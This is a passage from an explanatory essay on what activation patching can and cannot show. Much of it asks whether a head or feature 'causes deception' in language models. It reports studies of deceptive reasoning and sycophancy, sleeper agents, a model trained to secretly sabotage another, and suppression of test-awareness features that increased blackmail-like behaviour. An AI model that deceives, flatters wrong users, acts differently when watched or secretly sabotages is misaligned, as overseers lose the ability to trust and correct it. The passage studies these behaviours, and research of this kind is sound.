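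In a network, researchers can run the experiment that the second condition describes by removing one component and patching later ones with their own activations from the original run. Gong and colleagues did this when they froze the backups. Their result shows that the Name Movers were responsible for more of the score than the first removal suggested. It doesn't show that the Name Movers caused the model to prefer "Mary", because the average logit difference was still about 1.7, so the model usually preferred "Mary" without them. Freezing L10H7 as well would probably lower the score further, because that head would keep lowering the right name's logit.

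This test combines a missing head with an inactive backup, which the model may never produce, so the objections to off-distribution activations apply. The definition can also give odd results. In the erasure network above, x is 5, f is −5 and the output is 0. Holding f at −5 and setting x to 0 changes the output to −5, so x counts as an actual cause of the output being 0, even though f always cancels it.

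The 2015 paper offers usefulness as the standard for its definition and doesn't claim to have proved the definition right. Under that definition, if both rocks hit the bottle at once, each throw is only part of a cause, because we have to change both throws to save the bottle. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists later alternatives, including one that counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary member of any sufficient set of conditions. Under that alternative, each throw is a cause by itself.

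### When dependence does not carry through

Mueller also warns that counterfactual dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

In a network, patching head A might change head B, and patching B might change the answer, while patching A leaves the answer as it was. The first two results therefore don't justify the claim that the answer would have been different without A. To test that claim, a researcher has to patch A and check whether the answer changes.

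The reverse mistake is to ignore everything that doesn't affect the answer. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a small model, had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but hadn't found what produced it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. This revealed detectors for particular numbers, which feed detectors for lists of numbers, which feed detectors for increasing sequences. Some of these detectors were missing from the original circuit, even though they help explain how the model recognises a sequence.

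### When removal does change the output

If replacing a component's activation changes the model's answer, that shows what the model does with that particular replacement. Saying that the model needed the component is a stronger claim, because it implies that nothing else in the network could have preserved the answer, whatever the replacement.

Replacing a component's output may itself do damage. Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for cases where later components perform worse because of the ablation. LayerNorm's rescaling can also distort the result. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, they found a head that raised the correct token's score, but setting its output to zero sometimes raised that score further. No later head or MLP layer could have responded, so the increase came from LayerNorm.

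A component can also be necessary for reasons largely unrelated to the behaviour under study. GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects poorly without its first MLP layer, but if the model needs that layer to process any text, we can't conclude from this result that the layer does anything specific to names. A control task would help to distinguish a general need for the layer from a specific one.

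Whether a component is necessary also depends on which other components are present. L11H2 helps only once the Name Movers are removed, so it is unnecessary in the intact network but closer to necessary in the damaged one.

### Which claims survive a backup

Suppose head A is active when a model lies, and head B can also produce the lie. In the preemption case, A's activity suppresses B, and B produces the lie if A is missing. In the overdetermination case, both heads are active and either alone is enough to produce the lie. The 2015 definition determines which heads count as causes in each case.

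| Claim | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Without A, the model would not have lied | False | False |
| Without A, and with B held at its actual output, the model would not have lied | True | False |
| Without A and B, the model would not have lied | True | True |
| A caused the lie | True | A is part of the cause |
| B caused the lie | False | B is part of the cause |

"A caused the lie" can therefore be true while "without A, the model would not have lied" is false. In the preemption case, A explains how the lie came about, but removing A will not prevent the lie because B will produce it instead.

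## Whether a measured effect holds elsewhere and singles out one explanation

People who use a patching result usually care about runs that nobody has tried. An engineer who finds that overwriting an attention head stops a model from lying on 50 test prompts wants the overwrite to work on users' prompts too, and to keep working after someone changes another part of the model.

That hope can fail for three unrelated reasons. The head may have a different effect on the new prompts. The average over the 50 prompts may be inaccurate because the sample is small. Or the engineer may have measured the effect correctly but explained it wrongly, because a different mechanism could produce the same results on these prompts and different results elsewhere.

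### When another component changes

Suppose component A feeds component B, and B normally copies A's value. Write a and b for the two values, both of which are 0 in the clean run. Here are two possible rules for the output:

f = b

f = b + 2a(b − a)

| Run | a | b | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 1, A stays clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
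| A set to 1, B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Patching A alone makes b equal to a, and patching B alone leaves a at 0. The extra term is zero in both cases, whatever value the researcher inserts, so no single patch can distinguish the rules. One more run, with a = 1 and b = 0, would show a difference of 2, but a researcher who patches only one component at a time never makes that run. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* uses a general version of this argument to explain why patching one component at a time can miss interactions.

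How much single patches can miss depends on how A's output reaches B. The paper proves this for three idealised connections, with each component summarised by one number. If B is an affine function of A, as it is here, single patches can miss even a simple product term. If the connection is a normalisation step, they can miss only terms of degree five or more. If it is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, they miss no polynomial terms.

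With affine connections, single patches determine a smaller share of the rule as the number of components grows. A general cubic rule in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches supply only 7 independent constraints on them, leaving 30 per cent of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, so 71 per cent are undetermined.

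In trained models, single patches gave at least some information about every cubic rule that the paper considered. The paper analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. It used the first layer's effect on the second to work out which interaction single patches should reveal least. In 171 of the 185 runs, the average squared size of that interaction was over ten times larger under joint patching, which sets both layers' outputs at once, than under single patches.

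This result shows only how easily an experiment could detect such an interaction if the model had one. The runs also share prompts and tasks, and the analysis was chosen after the data were inspected.

### The four-point contrast

A researcher can test directly whether B's effect changes when A does. The four-point contrast combines the outputs of four runs, in which the researcher holds any component that isn't changed at its clean value:

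contrast = (both changed − only A changed) − (only B changed − neither changed)

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect while A is clean. If each change is from 0 to 1, the first rule above gives (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. The second rule gives (1 + 2) − (1 − 0) = 2, because B's effect rises from 1 to 3. The arithmetic is the same as for the interaction within a single patch, but it compares two named components instead of one component and everything else. Single patches generally don't provide either output in the first bracket, so each test takes two extra runs.

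The paper applied this test to the connection from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. It paired four S-Inhibition Heads with three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations gave usable data. In the median case, changing the S-Inhibition Head changed the Name Mover's effect by a root mean square of 2.62 per cent of its typical size over 256 tested states. The largest change among those states was 17.4 per cent in the median case. The Name Mover's measured effect can therefore usually be reused on this connection with little error.

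However, the experiment forced the Name Mover's output to chosen values, so the S-Inhibition Heads couldn't affect it as they usually do. The small contrast means that the two heads' outputs have nearly additive effects on the logit difference, but the Name Mover might still write a different name if the S-Inhibition Head changed. Wang and colleagues' original patch, which made the model prefer "John", is evidence that it often would.

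A later replication, registered in advance, used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast stayed within both size limits in all eight. The plan also included a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those heads' contrasts were too close to rounding error to measure reliably. Because the plan required every criterion to be met, the paper calls the result exploratory.

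A curve fitted to single-patch data predicted the contrast too poorly to replace the extra runs. A cubic rule fitted this way had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 logits for assuming no interaction.

### New prompts

A new prompt changes many activations at once, and a component's effect often changes with them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on many prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. If the average effect is 1, effects of 0.5 and 1.5 are common. The effects vary because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error.

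The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a gradient-based estimate to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections with each other, although circuits within each group shared many. Templates also affected the circuits for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

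They conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every way of phrasing the task. They also conclude that the effect of steering a circuit is hard to predict on an unfamiliar template. They hoped that sparse training, which makes a model rely on fewer connections, would force the model to use one circuit for all templates, but they found no strong evidence that this happened.

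Méloux, Portet and Peyrard got more encouraging results when they paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.80, which for circuits of equal size means that they share about 89 per cent of their connections. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one compares circuits for single prompts and the other compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. The paraphrasing test also left out subject-verb agreement, where the split between templates was stark.

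Arad and colleagues describe a competition that tested circuits for identifying indirect objects on a hidden set of sentences with new names and objects. The best circuits for GPT-2 small scored within 0.02 of 0, which is a perfect match with the full model's behaviour, while random circuits scored 0.75. Circuits therefore seem to carry over to new names more easily than to new sentence structures.

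### Noisy estimates

Two samples of prompts can also give different circuits even when the model treats both samples alike. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested this by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and found a circuit for each. The average Jaccard index was only 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. Newly generated datasets for the same tasks gave 0.79, which suggests that bootstrapping exaggerates how much the circuits would differ if the study were repeated with fresh prompts.

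Changing the settings of the discovery method for indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced an overlap index as low as 0.07. The two circuits had 6 and 9 connections and shared only one of the 14 distinct connections. But each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, so their low overlap is not strong evidence that circuits which do reproduce the model's behaviour differ from one another.

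Some of the noise comes from gradient estimates and is avoidable. Most of these studies move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, average the gradient over the steps, and multiply the average by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then add the results. Suppose there are two steps. The gradient is 10 in the first, while the activation stays at 0, and 1 in the second, while the activation rises from 0 to 1. The older method gives 5.5 × 1 = 5.5, and theirs gives 10 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. In their tests on samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with the new method overlapped at least as much as those found with the older one, and often more.

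They also found that a circuit's faithfulness score on a single prompt can be very poor just because the full model's output barely changes. The score is the change in the circuit's output divided by the change in the full model's, so if these are 0.05 and 0.01, the score is 5 instead of the ideal 1, even though the changes differ by only 0.04.

Asiaee offers a statistical guarantee for averages. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the average covers. The method then gives a range that contains the true average with, say, 95 per cent confidence, however often the researcher checks the results along the way. With an ordinary confidence interval, a researcher who keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

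Asiaee tested five circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 heads. Each test copied the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run and measured the share of the logit difference this restored. The average share restored ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 across the circuits, and 102 to 118 tests per circuit were enough to certify an average of at least 0.90.

Such a certificate covers only the prompts and interventions the researcher stated. Asiaee also compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped some of those units' activations between images. The two networks gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time when the test swapped each activation with probability 0.1, but only 69 per cent of the time when the probability was 0.5.

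Certification also gives no basis for choosing between the five circuits, since all of them passed. Asiaee describes the method as solving the estimation problem, which leaves the identification problem open.

### Several explanations of one network

Five circuits that pass the same test need not conflict, because the smaller ones may be parts of the larger ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for real conflicts in networks so small that they could list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

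They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, 535.8 different assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted each circuit. They then took two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 ways in total to map their steps to neurons.

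When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further.

The count of 85 circuits exaggerates the conflict, because circuits that differ by one connection count separately and each of the 85 can compute XOR by itself. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because the interchange interventions supported both.

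One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Another reply is that researchers could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments.

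Tiny networks also may not resemble language models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, links a network's activations to an algorithm's variables through a trained linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five assumptions:

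- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. Since an activation determines the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and pick an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

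In experiments, the problem appeared even without the last assumption. Non-linear maps trained for indirect object identification reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

When the training and test sentences used different names, the map did badly on the test sentences, so its earlier success depended on names it had seen in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and over the course of the model's training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. That is some reason to trust linear maps more, but they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may learn part of the task instead of finding it in the model.

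The theorem casts doubt on moving from a patching result to a claim about which algorithm a head belongs to, if the evidence for that claim is a high score from a flexible map. A patch that copies the head's whole output from another run is unaffected, because the researcher trains no map.

### Telling the failures apart

If two research groups study the same behaviour in the same model and publish different circuits, the overlap between the circuits can't show why they differ.

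| Possible reason | If both groups test many more prompts of the same kinds | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The groups used different kinds of prompt, on which the components have different effects | The circuits still differ | Exact patches, reported separately for each kind of prompt |
| The estimates are noisy | The circuits become more alike | Larger samples, or exact patches instead of gradient estimates |
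| Both circuits explain the results equally well | Both still fit | An intervention for which the two explanations predict different outputs |

In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues note that the instability they measured may come partly from small samples and approximations, so it doesn't prove that rival explanations exist. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. The method may have been alternating between distinct circuits, or a few connections may have been close to the cut-off for inclusion.

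Some counterfactual claims are justified even when the results haven't ruled out a rival explanation. In the example with A and B, "If A had been 1 and B had responded as usual, the output would have been 1" is true under both rules, so the researcher doesn't need to know which rule is right. But "If A had been 1 and B had stayed at 0, the output would have been 0" is true only under the first rule, and single patches can't support it, however many the researcher runs.

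## What the claim "this component causes deception" would need

A researcher can check an exact claim about one patched run by doing that run. The claim "this component causes deception" is harder to check because it doesn't specify most of the experiment.

| Part of the claim | What a researcher has to specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The component | One head, a set of heads, or a direction in activation space | A set can have an effect that none of its members has alone |
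| The replacement | Zero, an average, or the value from an honest run | The same head can seem to help with one replacement and harm with another |
| The inputs | The prompts, including any role or goal they assign | A head might matter only when the model plays a dishonest character |
| The output | The score of one word, the probability of a sentence, or how often the whole answer misleads | A score can fall a long way without changing the answer |
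| Deception | A false answer, a false answer that serves a goal, or an attempt to mislead | Each meaning needs different evidence |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet, because "deception" describes why a model gave a false answer, and a patched run shows only whether the answer changed.

### Deception by coin flip

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether the system announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it.

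This combination only looks like a plan to deceive. The second coin doesn't depend on the first, and nothing in the system favours concealment because of its effect on the user. Biasing the coins would make the combination more common, but both of those facts would still hold.

The example also shows that a counterfactual about deception can be true even when no part of the system has the function of misleading anyone. If someone had turned over the second coin, the system would have promised to admit the trade, and so would not have deceived.

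Shkolnikov defines deceit as output that misrepresents information the system has, where the system intends to mislead the recipient and achieve some objective, which can come from a prompt. A looser definition, which Shkolnikov attributes to Park and colleagues, covers any system that regularly causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so a poker program that bluffs qualifies. The looser definition is enough to judge whether a product will mislead its users. But a claim that a head causes deception usually suggests the stricter one, because the claim gives a reason for the false statement.

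### Four ways to misread a false answer

Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from deceptive behaviour.

| Name | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | Treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had already made the choice |
| Selection misattribution | Treating a false answer as the one the model preferred, when random sampling picked it |
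| Utility misattribution | Treating a preference for a false answer as proof that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it |
| Emergence misattribution | Treating deception as the model's own strategy, when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it |

Shkolnikov tested for these in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, the models saw ten options and had to choose one secretly, replying only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same internal state each time and could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. If the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The models could therefore keep track of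 a secret that existed, but their changing answers in the original game weren't lies, because they had never made a choice.

A second experiment showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. They usually gave the true answer, "Yes", a higher probability, but sampling sometimes picked "No". The sampler could pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one response in five was false in those cases. In the rest, the sampler discarded the less likely answer before choosing. Patching studies that measure logits avoid mistaking a sampled answer for the more likely one, because they read the scores before the sampler picks a word.

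### Why a push towards a false answer is not enough

Suppose an automated trader has used an insider tip, and its manager asks whether it received non-public information. The false answer is "No". A researcher finds that an attention head raises the score of "No" relative to "Yes" by 2. At least three kinds of head could have that effect.

| What the head promotes | Tip used, manager doesn't know | Tip used, manager already knows | No tip |
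|---|---|---|---|
| The word "No" | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| False answers | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Answers that mislead the manager to the trader's advantage | +2 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that covers only the first situation can't distinguish these heads. If there was no tip, "No" is true, so a head that promotes false answers lowers the score of "No". A false confession would bring the trader no advantage, so the third kind of head has no effect when there was no tip.

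Shkolnikov compared the first two situations in whole models by changing the prompt instead of patching. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. With positively framed questions, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

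This is evidence that the manager's knowledge affects the answer, but the prompt in which the manager knows also repeats that the trader heard about the merger before it was public. That repetition might make "Yes" more likely regardless of who knew about it. A cleaner test would repeat that fact in both prompts and change only who had heard it. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

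In another experiment, the trader was instructed to maximise quarterly returns. If the models were pursuing that goal, the instruction should have made them hide the tip more when hiding it protected the gains and less when hiding it forfeited them. With positively framed questions, the instruction increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen. This could be better explained by the models playing a profit-seeking character than by their calculating what was advantageous. Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory because checks on whether the models understood the payoffs fell short.

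A final experiment tested where the strategy came from by comparing two prompts. One gave the trader a motive for concealment, and the other also suggested presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When a model hides the tip without being told how, Shkolnikov can't tell where the strategy came from, since the model may have learned it from its training data.

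### Patching heads where deception becomes likely

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, patched attention heads in four reasoning models, using five scenarios: a card game with bluffing, a guide to a maze, a financial adviser, a used-car seller, and a job candidate negotiating pay. To find where the models turned towards deception, they cut the written reasoning after various sentences, had the model continue 50 times from each cut, and counted the deceptive outcomes. They classed a sentence as a deceptive commitment if it raised the rate of deceptive outcomes by more than 30 percentage points.

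They compared each of these sentences with an honest one the model had produced from the same preceding text. Then they ran the model on the deceptive sentence, replaced the outputs of selected heads with their outputs on the honest one, and measured how far the average token probability of the deceptive sentence fell. They selected the heads on the card game by ranking them with gradient estimates and taking the smallest group that at least halved this probability. The groups ranged from 8 heads in one model to 128 in another.

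As a control, they patched the same heads with activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated texts. The table shows the percentage fall in probability.

| Model | Card game, honest source | Card game, unrelated deceptive source | Other scenarios, honest source | Other scenarios, unrelated deceptive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 53.2 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 20.6 |
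| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 45.5 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4 | 67.1 | 77.3 | 69.1 |

Honest sources had a larger effect than deceptive ones in every model, so the damage done by overwriting a head doesn't explain the whole result. But it could explain much of it, since in GPT-OSS-20B the deceptive sources had about 89 per cent of the effect of the honest ones.

The honest sentence also differs from the control sentences in more than honesty, because it continues the same text as the deceptive sentence, while the controls come from elsewhere. Activations from any sentence that fits the text could make that sentence's own next words more likely and the original words less likely. Merrill and Srivastava could test this by patching from a second deceptive sentence that continues the same text, such as a bluff with a different card. If that lowered the probability of the original words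 just as much, honesty would not explain the effect.

Role-play and instruction-following could give similar results. Merrill and Srivastava never told the models to deceive, but they told the maze guide to maximise its earnings by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, so recommending a longer route follows the assigned goal. In the pay negotiation, claiming a higher offer from elsewhere was one of three actions the prompt listed. The honest and deceptive sentences share a prompt, so the heads can't merely register that the model has a role. They might still affect how far the model pursues the role's goal.

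Another possibility is that the heads track whether an answer is right or wrong in general, because the deceptive option is often also the incorrect one. For example, the cards don't match the claim, the route isn't the shortest, or the investment is the worst on offer. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that in the maze they count every detour as deceptive, even if the model simply made a mistake. Patching the heads on honest mistakes would help distinguish tracking deception from tracking errors.

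The results also cover only part of the deception in these scenarios. A sharp commitment occurred in 58.2 per cent of deceptive reasoning texts from R1-Distill Qwen-7B, but in only 16.0 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-20B. The patching experiments don't show what happens in texts where deception gradually becomes likely.

A steering experiment gives more direct evidence about behaviour. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, Merrill and Srivastava calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the 32 selected heads and added it while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. They did this at ten points per scenario where deception was likely. The rate of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They consider this a lower bound on what steering could achieve, because the model could return to the deceptive plan once the steering stopped.

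The study therefore supports the claim that inserting honest activations at these heads makes particular deceptive sentences less likely and, for one model, that steering the heads makes deceptive outcomes somewhat less common in these scenarios. It doesn't show that the heads carry an intention to mislead.

### Heads that sycophancy and lying share

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for heads involved in both lying and sycophancy, here meaning agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between two kinds of prompt.

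| Task | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer and asks if it is correct | The user suggests the right answer and asks if it is correct |
| Factual lying | A request to judge a false statement | A request to judge a true statement |
| Instructed lying | An instruction to lie as a dishonest assistant | An instruction to answer truthfully as an honest assistant |

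In twelve models, between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for factual lying. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both.

"Factual lying" is a confusing name, because a model can judge a false statement without lying about it. Pandey uses "lying" only for an internal signal that distinguishes true assertions from false ones. General truth-tracking would therefore produce the same overlap, and one of Pandey's controls suggests that it did. The overlap in Gemma-2-2B stayed at 13 of 15 when the lying task was replaced with ordinary factual questions that still required a judgement of correctness, but fell to 5 when no such judgement was required.

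The instructed-lying task involves false statements, but its prompts also differ in the role and instruction they give. A head that responds to either could rank highly without being involved in deception. Instructed lying shared fewer top heads with sycophancy in most of the seven models Pandey tested, including Gemma-2-2B (6 of 15) and Phi-4 (10 of 40).

An overlap between rankings is evidence only of association, because a head's output can differ between prompts without affecting the answer. Pandey also patched individual connections and found that their effects on the three tasks were almost perfectly correlated in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4. This suggests that the tasks share some machinery, but it doesn't show what that machinery is for.

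When Pandey set the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with wrong users 81 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. This result counts against calling the heads a cause of deception, because they seem to suppress false agreement in the intact model. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so the same selection method found heads with opposite effects in the two models.

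In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages gave no evidence that the heads were necessary for the behaviour. Pandey attributes this result to redundancy. Patching and other interventions did show an effect in these models.

Pandey's results support the claim that the shared heads carry information about whether a statement is correct, and that interfering with them can change how often a model defers to a user. That signal is also some evidence that sycophantic models don't simply fail to detect the error. But a model could detect an error and still agree out of learned politeness, without aiming to mislead anyone.

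### Suppressing features in a released model

AI companies also intervene on their own models before release. In the earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed activity that they associated with recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour became more common. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, one of the relevant features represented "fake or suspicious content", so suppressing it might also have made the model less suspicious in general.

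Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and described the results in that model's 2025 system card, a report on its abilities and risks. This time it also suppressed random features to find out how much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

| Test | Suppressing test awareness | Suppressing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour | Modest rise in misaligned behaviour | Similar but weaker effect |
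| Blackmail scenario | Slight rise with some of the directions | No rise |
| Instructions from a developer to mislead users | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes a change of similar size |

The blackmail result is the clearest because the random features didn't reproduce it, but the effect was small. In the test about misleading users, the model usually failed by not telling users about the developer's instruction, and it still didn't give them harmful advice. Anthropic concluded that test awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on that score. Although none of these experiments suppressed a component for deception, they show how a feature for another concept can affect deceptive behaviour, and why the effect needs comparing with that of random features.

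The system card also describes a feature that Anthropic labelled "fraud/deception" because it responded to scams and false identities. It was often active when the model played a human character, even in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. If a researcher suppressed this feature and the model lied less, the feature might have affected deception, role-play or both.

In another case, an early version of the model searched the web, received invented news stories about Anthropic, and didn't mention them to the user. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was active at the time. So was a feature for ignoring prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input), which Anthropic had trained the model to do. Anthropic recorded both features but didn't suppress them in this case, so the evidence doesn't show that either one caused the omission.

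### Models trained to deceive

Researchers can know where a deceptive strategy came from if they train a model to use it. A model with a deliberately trained flaw is called a model organism. Shkolnikov mentions "sleeper agents", whose trained deception survived later safety training, and AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours that researchers instilled through synthetic examples. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* describes another, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained to secretly sabotage a hypothetical model called GPT-5. Further training against such behaviour suppressed the goal in most contexts but not all.

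Models trained to deceive would be useful for testing patching, because the researcher knows what the method should find. If a head causes the trained deception, patching it should reduce deception in the trained model but have much less effect on a copy without that training. Patching the same head in a third copy, trained to make innocent mistakes on the same questions, would show whether the head affects errors in general. Success would show that patching can find deliberately trained deception, but deception that arises without such training might depend on other heads. Neither Merrill and Srivastava nor Pandey ran this test.

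### Controls that remove only the relevant information

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes as a general rule that a control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but lack the information that the claim is about. Only the effect beyond that of the control counts as support.

The experiments behind this proposal gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models later explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether their explanations still depended internally on the expert's suggestion.

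In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that almost perfectly predicted which option the expert had named. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry, which many researchers would take as confirmation. But a new direction, fitted by the same method to scrambled labels that carried no information about which option the expert had named, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the suggestion.

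The same control would work for a deception direction. A researcher could shuffle the labels "honest" and "deceptive", refit the direction, and compare the effects. The researcher should also measure how much each intervention changes the activations, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. If the control fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment hasn't established the claim. The component might still play the proposed role in a way that this intervention didn't detect.

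### Claims from weakest to strongest

The table starts with a claim that a simple patching experiment can support and ends with one that no laboratory experiment can support alone.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would refute or undermine it | Does a study meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching this head lowers the score of the false answer on these prompts | Exact patches with a stated replacement | The score doesn't fall when someone repeats the patches | Yes, for sets of heads and whole sentences: Merrill and Srivastava |
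| With this replacement, the model would not have told this particular lie | A replay of the whole answer with the same random numbers | The replay still contains the lie | No, the studies report averages, but the test is simple |
| The effect depends on the honesty of the source | A larger effect from honest sources than from deceptive ones that fit the same text | Both kinds of source have the same effect | Partly: Merrill and Srivastava used deceptive sources from unrelated texts |
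| Intervening here makes the model deceive less often | Complete answers, checked against known facts | Random heads or scrambled labels give the same reduction | Partly: Merrill and Srivastava steered one model in five scenarios |
| The head promotes false answers as such | An effect that follows the false answer when the facts, wording and role change | The head promotes the same word when it is true, or has no effect without the role | No: Pandey found heads that track correctness, but silencing them had opposite effects in two models |
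| The head makes the model respond to the advantage of misleading someone | A larger effect when the listener doesn't know the truth and the lie brings a benefit | An equal effect when the listener already knows or the lie brings no benefit | No: Shkolnikov tested whole models, not heads |
| The head carries a deceptive strategy that the model developed itself | Deception without a goal or tactic in the prompt, and evidence that training didn't supply it | The deception disappears without the prompt's goal or certain training data | No: Shkolnikov could not identify the origin |
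| Without this head, the model would not have deceived in deployment | Complete answers from a representative sample of real use, with the head replaced throughout | The model still deceives in real use, perhaps through a backup | No |

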